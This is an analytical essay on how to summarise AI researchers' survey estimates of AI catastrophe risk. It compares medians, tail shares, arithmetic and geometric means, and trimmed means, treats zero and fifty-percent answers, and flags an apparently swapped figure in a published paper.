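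Whether a majority of respondents meets a 5% threshold depends on whether the threshold includes 5% itself. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, but no more than half can have given more than 5%, because the median was 5%.

The 2025 journal version of the paper uses both "at least" and "greater than" 10% for the same numbers. In the abstract, Grace and colleagues write that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave "at least a 10% chance" to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the section on the extinction questions, they describe the 51% as the share who estimated "a greater than 10% chance". They label the chart of these shares "10% or higher".

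The correct phrase is "at least", as the paper's own figures show. The 51% comes from the loss-of-control question, which had 661 answers and a median of 10%. If 51% of respondents had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%, so the 51% must include people who answered exactly 10%. The preprint has the same mixture of wordings.

A threshold that few people choose as their answer avoids the problem. In 2022 hardly anyone can have answered between 6% and 9%, so the share at 7% or more was between 48% and 50%, and it would hardly matter whether a reporter wrote "at least 7%" or "more than 7%". The drawback is that a 7% threshold looks odd in a headline.

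### A figure that cannot be right

The journal paper also gives tail shares by how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among the 1,113 who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, a surprisingly high 71% supposedly put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% among the 621 who had thought little or very little.

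| | Had thought little (621) | Had thought a lot (1,113) |
|---|---|---|
| Share above 10%, extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
| Share above 10%, extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |
| Median, extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Median, extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

The medians come from another table in the same appendix and are inconsistent with the shares. If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, its median must be above 10%, but the paper gives 5%. For extremely good outcomes, a median of 15% means that at least half of the group gave 15% or more, so the share above 10% cannot be 41%.

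Swapping the 41% and the 71% resolves both contradictions and fits the overall share of 38%. About 970 of the 2,704 respondents to the long-run impact question belong to neither group, and most of them presumably said they had thought about the subject a moderate amount. If 71% of the people who had thought a lot answered 10% or more, only about 2% of those 970 could have done so, given the overall share. If 41% did, the share among the 970 is about 37%, between the shares for the other two groups, as one would expect.

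The column for people who had thought little has a smaller problem. Its median is exactly 10%, which is consistent with 68% of them answering 10% or more, but not with 68% answering above 10%. This looks like the same confusion between "more than" and "at least".

The January 2024 preprint has the same percentages and medians, so the mistake predates the journal version. The swap is an inference that could be checked against the released answers. Until someone does that, anyone who quotes the 71% should say that it conflicts with the median for the same respondents.

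The organisers write that people who had thought more about the subject were substantially more likely to give extremely bad outcomes more than 10%, and substantially less likely to do so for extremely good ones. Swapping the two numbers, the likely correction, weakens this claim. The shares for extremely bad outcomes become 41% among those who had thought more and 34% among those who had thought less. This 7-point gap is nearly 3 standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is much smaller than the printed gap of 37 points. For extremely good outcomes, the shares become 71% and 68%, a difference well within chance and in the opposite direction to the one the organisers describe.

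## The mean and its dependence on the highest answers

The mean depends on the exact value of every answer, unlike a tail share. On the long-run impact question, the mean was 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, while the median was 5% in both years.

### Why the mean is so far above the median

Answers must fall between 0% and 100%, so an answer can be at most 5 points below a median of 5% but up to 95 points above it. If one respondent answers 100%, it takes nineteen answers of 0% to bring the mean down to 5%.

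The formula mean = ∫ S(t) dt, where S(t) is the share of respondents who answered above t, shows how much each range of answers contributed to the 2022 mean of 14%. A quarter of respondents answered 0%, so S(t) was at most 75%. The range from 0% to the median of 5% therefore contributed at most 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 points, and the range above the median contributed at least 10.

The 14 points can also be divided among groups of respondents. The published shares give the size of each group and limit how much it could have contributed.

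| Answer in 2022 | Share of respondents | Points contributed to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0 |
| above 0%, below 10% | 27% | at most 1.5 |
| 10% or more, below 50% | 39% | 3.9 to 9.5 |
| 50% or more | 9% | 4.5 to 9 |

The bottom row starts at 4.5 because 9% of respondents gave at least 50%, and 0.09 × 50 = 4.5. That 9% therefore contributed nearly a third of the mean, and possibly much more. If their average answer was 70%, they contributed 6.3 points, or 45% of the mean. Without them, the mean would be at most 10.4%. The 52% of respondents who answered below 10% contributed at most about a tenth of the full mean.

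This top group was also the one that grew after 2016, from 3% to 9% of respondents. If six in every hundred respondents had changed their answer from 5% to 50%, the median would not have moved, but the mean would have risen by 2.7 points, more than half of its rise from 9% to 14%.

### The fall from 14% to 9%

The mean fell by five points after 2022, so answers above 10% must have become rarer or lower. The drop in the share at 10% or more does not show this. If ten people in a hundred had gone from 10% to 5%, that share would have fallen from 48% to 38%, but the mean would have fallen by only half a point.

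By the area formula, the part of the 2022 curve below the 10% threshold contributed at most 6.25 points to the mean, which leaves at least 7.75 for the part above it. In 2023 the part below contributed at least 4.8 points, which leaves at most 4.2. Even allowing for rounding in the two means, the area above 10% shrank by at least a third. The curves may still cross somewhere above 10%, but the 2023 curve was much lower on average over that range.

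Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in the mean. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation of the answers divided by √n, and for answers between 0 and 100 with a mean of 14, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(14 × 86), or about 35. The standard error is therefore at most 1.5 points for 2022. The limit is 0.55 points for 2023 and 1.6 points for the difference between the two years. The fall is at least three standard errors, or 2.5 if the real fall was only 4 points.

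The fall in the mean from 2022 to 2023 is also more robust than the fall in the tail share to people quitting the 2022 survey partway through. If all 179 of them would have answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 2023 mean, but the share answering 10% or more would have been 36%, slightly below the 2023 share. Neither calculation covers people who ignored the invitation.

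Grace and colleagues found that the mean probability of extremely good outcomes fell along with the mean for "extremely bad", while the medians for both stayed the same. The lower mean for "extremely bad" therefore does not show that researchers became more optimistic. The results would also fit a 2023 sample with fewer people who held strong views of either kind, possibly because everyone was offered $50.

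### The mean as a pooled probability

The mean of 14% is a poor description of what a typical researcher thinks, since more than half of the 2022 respondents gave less than 10%. It is easier to justify as a way to pool the answers into one estimate.

Statisticians call the mean of several people's probabilities a linear opinion pool, a method that *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces back at least to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961. The general formula is

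P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where p₁ to pₙ are the experts' probabilities and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. As *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains, each weight represents how much the person doing the pooling trusts that expert. With equal weights, P is the ordinary mean.

Equal weights suit someone who believes that one of the n experts is right but cannot tell which, because each expert then has a 1/n chance of being right.

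The median can lead to a different decision from the mean. Suppose that 100 engineers inspect a dam. Sixty look only at the wall and put the chance of collapse at 1%. Forty also look at the foundations, find cracks and put the chance at 40%. A repair would cost $10 million and a collapse $100 million, so the repair is worth making if the chance is above 10%. The median is 1% and the mean is 16.6%. An owner who cannot tell which engineers to trust should repair the dam. An owner who goes by the median would leave it alone, even if the forty engineers had said 99%.

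There is some evidence that minorities like this deserve attention. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää, MacKay and colleagues, 2024) cites recent studies which found that paying attention to contrarian minorities can improve a group's pooled forecasts. Those studies identified the minorities by asking forecasters about their own ability or other people's. The paper shows how to find them from the skew of the forecasts alone, and the answers about AI catastrophe are skewed. But forecasters can learn from past questions whether a minority tends to be right, and there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

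A second advantage of the mean is that the five means for the long-run impact question add up to 100%, because each respondent's answers do. In AI Impacts' 2022 results the means were 24%, 26%, 18%, 17% and 14%, from best outcome to worst, which add up to 99% because of rounding. The medians were 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 60%. The average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome is therefore 17% plus 14%, or 31%. Adding the two medians gives 15%, which may not be the median of respondents' combined probabilities for those outcomes.

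However, the linear pool assumes that one expert is right and the rest are wrong. If each expert instead has a different piece of the evidence, their average will tend to be too close to some starting point, and the usual remedy is to "extremize" it by moving it further away. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters' evidence has moved them up from 20%, so the pooled forecast should be higher than 30%.

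This remedy needs a base rate, and AI catastrophe has none. Someone who starts from 1% should adjust the 14% upwards, and someone who starts from 50% should adjust it downwards. The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, which averages on a logarithmic scale, like the geometric mean, and is much more sensitive to very low answers.

### Careless and strategic answers

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton argued that a group that has to settle on a number should take the middle estimate instead of the mean, because a majority of voters will think any other figure too high or too low. The chapter *Statistical Investigations* in the biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* quotes his complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

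A few extreme answers can move the mean much further on an unbounded scale than on a bounded one. Respondents to the AI survey also estimated, with no upper limit, how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 90% chance of being feasible. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the 2023 answers, the median is 50 years and the mean is about 457,000 years. The organisers had recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years, and four of those among roughly 875 answers would be enough to produce that mean.

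Answers to the catastrophe questions can't go above 100%, which limits how far one answer can move the mean. A single 2022 respondent who switched from 0% to 100% would have raised the mean by 0.18 points. Raising it from 9% to 14% would have taken 28 such respondents, or 5% of the sample.

But smaller errors still affect the mean. If two respondents in a hundred misread the order of the outcomes and put 60% on "extremely bad" when they meant 5%, they would raise the mean by 1.1 percentage points. The organisers' checks would not catch this, because the form accepted any answers that added up to 100%.

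Respondents could also exaggerate on purpose. Someone who believes the risk is 20% and wants policymakers to worry can raise the mean by answering 100%, but this doesn't change the median, because 20% is already above it. Someone who believes the risk is 5% and wants to play it down can lower the mean by answering 0%, but only by a nineteenth as much as answering 100% would raise it. There is no evidence that anyone did either, and respondents could not have known that newspapers would quote the mean.

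### When 50% means "I don't know"

A subtler problem is that some people write 50% to mean "fifty-fifty", an expression for having no idea, rather than to give a probability. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) reached this conclusion in *Fifty-fifty=50%?* after finding implausibly many answers of 50% in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The excess disappeared when they offered respondents a scale with explicit options instead of a blank to fill in.

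In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) later asked 1,020 people for the chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know. People who had written 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. This was especially common among people with little education or poor numeracy, which is a reason to expect less of it among AI researchers.

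Uninformative answers of 50% can be very common, though. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, studied Americans' forecasts of stock returns between 1999 and 2001. Respondents had also given the lowest and highest values they thought possible, so he could check whether their probabilities were consistent with those limits. He found that at least 65% of the answers of 50% conveyed no information.

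Suppose this was also true of the AI survey, and every 2022 respondent in the top group wrote exactly 50%. Dropping 65% of them would lower the mean from 14% to about 12%, and dropping all of them would lower it to about 10%. Answers of 50% therefore can't explain why the mean is so far above the median. They could explain part of the rise since 2016, but only if researchers became more likely to write 50% because they had no opinion.

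The long-run impact question probably attracts fewer such answers than the extinction questions, which ask respondents to fill in a single probability, the format in which the bump appeared. The long-run impact question asks them to divide 100 points among five outcomes, and a respondent with no idea would naturally give each outcome 20. If 10% of respondents did that, they would add 2 points to the mean without holding any view about catastrophe.

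Gouret points out that deleting all the 50s would be a mistake because some of them are real estimates. They also made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers he identified, so deleting them would leave at least 30% of those answers in place. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) proposes a way to redistribute the excess 50s over other values instead. The Health and Retirement Study took a more direct approach in 2008, asking people who answered 50% whether they thought the two outcomes equally likely or were just unsure. The AI survey could easily add a similar follow-up question.

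### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median that drops the same percentage of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Dropping none gives the mean, and dropping all but the middle gives the median. For the five researchers who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%, dropping one answer from each end leaves a mean of 9%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 15.6% for all five.

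The two invented groups of 100 researchers from the discussion of interpolated medians show how trimming could change the survey's results. Their highest answers were left unspecified there, so they are chosen here to match the published means. Suppose that in the group modeled on the 2022 survey, 19 people answered 30% and 9 answered 60%. In the group modeled on 2023, 10 answered 20%, 6 answered 30% and 4 answered 60%.

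| Dropped from each end | Group like 2022 | Group like 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (the mean) | 14% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 9% | 5% |
| all but the middle (the median) | 5% | 5% |

The fall between the two groups remains after both trims and disappears only when the medians are compared. So in this example the fall does not depend on a few extreme answers, though the real figures would have to come from the released data.

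Trimming lowers the mean here because the answers removed from the low end are zeros, which add nothing to the total, while those removed from the high end are 30% and 60%. It also removes the minority whose views are the main reason for using a mean. A 10% trim drops all nine people who answered 60%, whether they were careless or had noticed a danger that others missed. The percentage to trim is a matter of judgement, like the threshold for a tail share.

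According to *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020), trimming the outermost forecasts can correct the linear pool's tendency to be underconfident when the individual forecasts differ widely. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means, to check whether HLMI forecasts had changed between 2022 and 2023. They found that the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance had moved about 12.5 years closer (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). They published no such test for the catastrophe questions.

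### How the choice changed the forecast dates

The choice between mean and median can make a large difference to the survey's forecasts of when AI will match humans. In the reanalysis that AI Impacts published in December 2024, Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers on HLMI and on "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. He took the median of respondents' probabilities for each year, whereas the organisers had averaged them and reported the two sets of answers separately.

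| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean, full automation of labor only | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

A post on the forum LessWrong soon presented the result under the title *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. But the move from 2047 to 2073 comes partly from combining the questions, and Adamczewski's dates are earlier than the figures for full automation of labor alone.

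The separate effect of the median is easier to see in the raw answers. Asked for the chance of full automation of labor within 20 years, respondents gave a mean of 12.3% and a median of 2%. As with catastrophe, most thought it very unlikely and a minority thought it likely. For dates far in the future, most respondents are nearly certain that it will have happened, and a minority of doubters keeps the mean below the median. The mean is closer to 50% than the median is whenever most people are near one end of the scale. This makes the mean higher for catastrophe, but it doesn't bias the mean towards alarm in general.

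Adamczewski uses the median but calls the mean a reasonable option. He rates the median's effect on the numbers as high and his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He chose it because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. He suspected that this was a theorem, and the COVID-19 comparison cites a 2013 proof. This reason does not apply to the catastrophe questions, which ask for one probability and no dates.

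He is much more confident about showing the range of answers. His charts shade the middle half of respondents' answers, because wider bands would fill most of the chart. He also advises against reducing the results to one year, and suggests reporting that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Where there is room, he would add that the middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. AI Impacts released his code with the report, so anyone can rerun the analysis with other choices.

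The same advice would suit the catastrophe questions. Based on the published shares, the middle half of the 2023 answers to the long-run impact question ran from a value below 5% to one between 10% and 25%. That range is more informative than either the median of 5% or the mean of 9% alone.

A February 2026 survey asked 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields, before a summit on existential risk, for the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine respondents answered 70% or more, contributing at least 10.7 of the mean's 34 points. That is nearly a third, a share similar to the top group's in 2022. The mean was 9 points above the median, as in 2022, but it was only 1.4 times the median, compared with almost three times in 2022. The question did not limit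 the cause to AI, and most people who attend such a summit have already decided that the risk is serious, so the 25% median is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

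## The geometric mean and the problem of zero answers

The main alternative to the arithmetic mean for pooling probabilities is an average on a logarithmic scale. It has done slightly better than the mean in most tests on questions with known answers, and it usually gives a much lower number for unlikely events. But calculating it for the AI surveys requires an arbitrary choice about how to treat zeros, because a quarter of the 2022 respondents to the long-run impact question answered 0%, and zero has no logarithm.

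### Two geometric means

For n people who give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the geometric mean of probabilities is

G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of odds applies the same formula to odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, o = p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and a probability of 10% is odds of 1/9. The pooled odds are

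O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and the pooled probability is O ÷ (1 + O). Statisticians call this the logarithmic pool, because it gives the same result as averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log odds).

For three researchers who answer 0.1%, 5% and 50%, the summaries are far apart:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.1 + 5 + 50) ÷ 3 | 18.4% |
| Median | the middle answer | 5% |
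| Geometric mean of odds | cube root of 0.001001 × 0.0526 × 1, or odds of 0.0375 | 3.6% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | cube root of 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 2.9% |

The two geometric means are close here because the odds of an unlikely event are almost the same as its probability. However, the geometric means of the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe don't add up to 100%, as they should. The same three researchers put the chance of no catastrophe at 99.9%, 95% and 50%, which have a geometric mean of 78.0%. Adding the 2.9% for catastrophe gives only 80.9%. The geometric mean of odds is equivalent to rescaling this total to 100%, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 2.9 / 80.9, or 3.6%.

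The rescaling matters more for likely events. In an example from the forum discussion *Aggregating forecasts*, one forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and another gives 99%. Their odds are 4 and 99, and the geometric mean of those odds converts to a probability of 95.2%. The plain geometric mean of the two probabilities is 89.0%.

### Arguments for a logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic scale, 0.1% and 1% are as far apart as 1% and 10%. This can be useful when one person knows much more than another. If an outsider puts a risk at 10% and an insider puts it at 0.1%, the mean is 5.05%. If the insider had said 0.01%, the mean would be almost the same, at 5.005%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

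The example is less persuasive than it looks because it assumes we know who the insider is. Anyone who knew that would give the insider more weight whichever average they used. In a survey of AI researchers, a respondent who answers 1 in 10,000 may be unusually well informed or may never have thought about the question.

A more technical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before or after pooling. Suppose that the three researchers in the table all learn something that is twice as likely to be true if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should double their odds, which raises their answers to 0.2%, 9.5% and 66.7%. The geometric mean of odds is then 7.0%, the same as if the original answers had been pooled first and the pooled odds doubled. With the mean, the two orders give different results.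 Pooling the three new answers gives 25.5%, but doubling the odds of the old mean of 18.4% gives 31.0%.

A pooling rule is called externally Bayesian if it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling their probabilities. A group that uses such a rule updates its beliefs as one rational person would. The statistician Christian Genest proved in 1984 that geometric pooling is essentially the only kind that has this property.

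Defenders of the mean reply that the evidence should also change how much we trust each researcher. The researcher who said 50% considered the new fact more likely than the others did, so that researcher should gain weight when it appears. If we multiply each researcher's weight by the probability they gave the evidence, the weights become proportional to 1.001, 1.05 and 1.5. The weighted mean of the three new answers is then 31.0%, the same as updating the old mean. So the mean also passes the test for someone who believes that one of the researchers is right and reweights them as evidence comes in.

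*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) examines what experts' answers would have to be like for each formula to be exactly right. According to the paper, averaging log odds is exact when two people repeat the same evidence. But people who have the same evidence and reason well would give the same answer, and then every kind of average is right. If they instead had independent evidence and both started from 50%, the correct method would be to add their log odds, so two answers of 10% would combine to 1.2%.

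Averaging log odds is also exactly right when two people have independent evidence and both overstate their log odds by a factor of two. Such a person would say 10% when their evidence justified 25%. It is hard to tell whether AI researchers overstate their log odds this way, because nobody knows what probabilities their evidence justifies.

The choice of average can also depend on how the pooled forecast will be scored. Two common measures are the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both. If one expert says 10% and another says 50%, the right average for each score beats the average result of picking an expert at random, whether or not the event happens. The mean, 30%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement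 in the Brier score, and the geometric mean of odds, 25%, gives the largest in the log score.

The log score heavily penalises anyone who gives a tiny probability to something that then happens, and it distinguishes sharply between 0.01% and 1%, whereas the Brier score hardly distinguishes between them. That difference is enormous for human extinction, which is a reason to prefer the logarithmic scale if the answers near zero are accurate.

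### Tests on questions with known outcomes

The best-known test is by Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. More than 1,300 experts forecast 69 geopolitical events, and the researchers pooled the forecasts with a formula that averages the log odds and multiplies the result by a constant. A constant above one extremizes the pooled forecast, moving it further from 50%. Their formula beat several widely used alternatives. The plain geometric mean of odds did worse than the formula but better than the mean and the median.

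A later comparison used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Most had between 34 and 188 forecasters. The table gives the average Brier scores. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| Pooling rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts | 330 later questions, more weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.128 | 0.114 | not given |
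| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.091 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.094 |

The geometric means did best each time, but the differences are small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule's score by more than switching from the mean to a geometric mean did. The advantage in the first row is probably a quirk of the site, because Metaculus forecasters tended to overestimate the chance that things would happen, and the geometric mean of probabilities is always a little lower than the geometric mean of odds. The advantage disappeared when another forecasting researcher later reran the test.

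At least part of the advantage of log odds has a simple explanation. When all the forecasts are on the same side of 50%, averaging log odds gives a more extreme result than averaging probabilities. That helps if the forecasters are underconfident, as those on Metaculus were before 2020. They have since become better calibrated, and the gap between the geometric mean of odds and the mean shrank from 0.006 to 0.004 on the later questions. If underconfidence explains the result, a mean extremized by the right amount might do as well.

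Extremizing raises the same doubt. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some constant will improve them in hindsight. On the Metaculus questions, a constant of 2.5 did worse than no constant, while a constant of 1.5 did better on recent questions. When the analyst who made the original comparison repeatedly chose the best constant for the last 100 questions and applied it to later ones, the results were almost the same as with the plain geometric mean of odds.

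Other tests found little difference between the rules. In 1978 the psychologist David Seaver asked 11 groups of four people 100 general-knowledge questions, and the mean and the geometric mean of odds did about equally well. But the answers he pooled were all between 5% and 95%, a range where the two rules usually give similar results.

Researchers who pool forecasts from language models have faced the same choice. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, pooled forecasts from its three best models. Both geometric means scored 0.194, while the median and the trimmed mean scored 0.197. Each score had a margin of error of about 0.023, so the test barely distinguishes the methods. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined forecasts from repeated runs of a model and found that averaging in log odds did not consistently beat the ordinary mean.

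That paper also gives an argument for the mean. Because the Brier score is a convex function of the forecast, the mean of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts do on average. The argument does not cover the geometric mean of odds, but the paper notes that this method is less affected by a failed run. If four runs return 95% and the fifth returns an uninformative 50%, the mean falls to 86% and the geometric mean of odds only to 91%. This could matter for the AI surveys if some respondents write 50% to mean "I don't know".

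### Near-zero answers and unresolved catastrophes

The sensitivity that makes the logarithmic scale attractive also lets one person override many. If ten people all say 10%, every average is 10%. If one of them changes their answer to one in a billion, the mean falls to 9%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.7%. At one in a trillion, it falls to 0.9%, even though the other nine people still say 10%. Probably nobody can tell the difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion for an event like this.

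The geometric mean can lead to strange decisions when one answer is close to zero. Suppose the owner of a dam should pay for a repair if the chance of collapse is above 10%. One engineer says 50% and another says one in a billion. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.003%, so the owner would not repair the dam, although one of the two engineers thinks it is as likely as not to collapse. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the owner would repair it.

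One reply is that two careful experts would almost never disagree that much, and that if they did, either one of them has decisive evidence or something has gone badly wrong, and no formula will help. That may be true of practised forecasters. But scientists sometimes calculate a probability of one in a trillion from a model and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. An AI researcher who answers "one in a billion" in a survey may be doing something similar.

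The choice between the rules therefore depends on where the disagreement comes from. The mean suits people who start from incompatible assumptions, only one of which can be right. The geometric mean of odds is more plausible for people who have each taken everyone else's arguments into account. AI researchers are probably a mixture, because many of the arguments are public but a lot of respondents have hardly thought about them.

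Sometimes neither rule works. Suppose that three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The first two look at their own cards, and each says that the third player has a 50% chance of holding the king. Neither of them can therefore hold the king, so the third player certainly has it. Any average of their two answers is 50%, but the right answer is 100%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises a different objection, using an example of three events of which exactly one will happen. Suppose one expert gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. The geometric mean of odds is then 40% for A, 40% for B and 10% for C, which adds up to only 90%. Rescaling the three geometric means of probabilities to total 100% instead gives 42.5%, 42.5% and 15%, so C gets 15% even though both experts gave it 10%.

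The long-run impact question has five outcomes, so pooling its answers on a logarithmic scale would give one figure for "extremely bad" if that outcome is treated as a yes-or-no question and another if all five outcomes are pooled together. The arithmetic mean gives the same figure either way.

A more basic doubt is whether scores on ordinary questions are relevant to catastrophe. On the Brier score, a forecast of 1% for something that does not happen scores 0.0001, and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. That difference is about 80 times smaller than the gap between the mean and the geometric mean of odds in the Metaculus test. Such a test can show which rule is better at telling 20% from 40%, but it barely measures accuracy in the range where the two rules differ most on extinction. The test also included no forecasts below 1%, so it did not show how either rule handles an answer of one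 in a million.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, specialists and practised forecasters estimated risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on short-run questions had no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. This removes one natural way of checking the formulas for combining estimates, which would be to see which one comes closest to the view of the best forecasters.

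The organisers also note that simple algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Any method that pulls forecasts towards zero scores well on such questions, and the geometric mean does this when most answers are below 50%. Good scores on these questions are not evidence about the size of an unresolved risk.

### A quarter of the answers are zero

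A single near-zero answer lowers the geometric mean much less in a large survey than in a group of ten people. If one of the 559 respondents in 2022 had changed their answer from 1% to one in a billion, the geometric mean would have fallen by only about 3% of its value. But AI Impacts reports that 25% of respondents to the 2022 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly 0%.

The geometric mean multiplies all the answers together, so a single zero makes the result zero. The odds of a 0% answer are also zero, so the geometric mean of odds has the same problem. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which compares ways of pooling language models' forecasts, follows the usual convention that the pool is 0% if any forecast is 0% and none is 100%, and 100% if any is 100% and none is 0%. If the forecasts include both 0% and 100%, the formula for the logarithmic pool becomes zero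 divided by zero.

The convention makes sense if a 0% answer means the respondent knows the event is impossible. Nobody could sensibly read the 2022 answers that way, since 48% of respondents gave the same outcome at least a 10% chance. Pooling all five outcomes would be no better. With 559 respondents, each outcome very likely has at least one 0% answer, in which case all five products are zero and can't be rescaled.

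The usual remedy is to replace each zero with a small positive number, the floor value. The geometric mean is then

G = f^z × H^(1 − z)

where f is the floor value, z is the share of respondents who answered zero and H is the geometric mean of everyone else's answers. With z = 0.25, dividing the floor by 10 divides G by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. Four such cuts, from 1% down to one in a million, divide it by 10.

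In the invented group of 100 researchers that matches the published 2022 figures, 25 answered 0%, 10 answered 1%, 17 answered 5%, 20 answered 10%, 19 answered 30% and 9 answered 60%.

| Floor value | Geometric mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 14.30% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 3.7% | 14.08% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 14.05% | 5% |
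| 0.001% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 14.05% | 5% |
| 0.0001% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 14.05% | 5% |

Depending on the floor chosen to replace zero answers, the geometric mean can be used to report that researchers put the risk at 6% or at 0.6%. The choice changes the arithmetic mean by at most a quarter of a percentage point and does not change the median. Grace notes in the AI Impacts FAQ that tiny probabilities entered as 0% or 1% don't affect the median and are "nearly irrelevant to the mean". She is right about the mean, but this rounding is probably the most important fact about the data for the geometric mean.

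In principle, the correct floor value is the geometric mean of what the people who answered 0% really believe. But they probably believe very different things. One may have rounded down from 0.4%, another may think the idea absurd, and a third may have left the box at its starting value of 0 after assigning all 100 points to the other outcomes. The survey has no follow-up question that would distinguish them.

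Dropping the zeros avoids choosing a floor, but it removes the least worried quarter of the respondents. In the invented group, the geometric mean of the remaining 75 answers is 10.3%, twice the median of the full group.

A more cautious approach would be to treat each zero as a range, as Giustinelli and colleagues do with rounded answers. If 0% means anything below 0.5%, the geometric mean of the invented group is somewhere between 0% and 4.8%, which is not very informative. The lower end stays at zero because someone who answered 0% might believe the chance is one in a trillion, or smaller.

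### How far apart the small answers can be

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some idea of what people write when they are willing to use very small numbers. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the organisers' *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and brought together experts in fields relevant to existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-run predictions. AI experts in the tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100.

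Of 163 forecasts of that risk, 7 were exactly zero, 6 of them from superforecasters. Among the other 156, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%, a ratio of almost 400,000. The lowest was about one in 100 billion. A survey respondent who uses only whole percentages cannot give an answer between 0% and 1%, although most of the range between those percentiles, measured as a ratio, lies there.

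The forecasts are so widely spread that the choice of average makes a large difference even without the zeros. Converted to a risk per year, they had a mean of 0.12%, a median of 0.013% and a geometric mean of 0.0055%, so the mean was about 22 times the geometric mean. The two kinds of geometric mean agree to three digits because nearly all the yearly risks are tiny.

The zeros matter less in the tournament because they make up only 4.3% of the forecasts, so each tenfold cut in the floor divides the geometric mean by only about 1.1. Adding the seven zeros back as one in a million would lower the mean by about 30%.

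Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. The participants had four months to think, some practice with probabilities, and incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither side changed the other's views much. So the spread in AI researchers' survey answers is unlikely to be just the result of haste, and it would probably not disappear if they had more time.

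The survey's organisers could reduce the number of zeros by asking for odds in the form "1 in X". But estimates fell sharply when Karger and colleagues tried that wording alongside examples of rare events, so the new answers would not be comparable with those from earlier waves.

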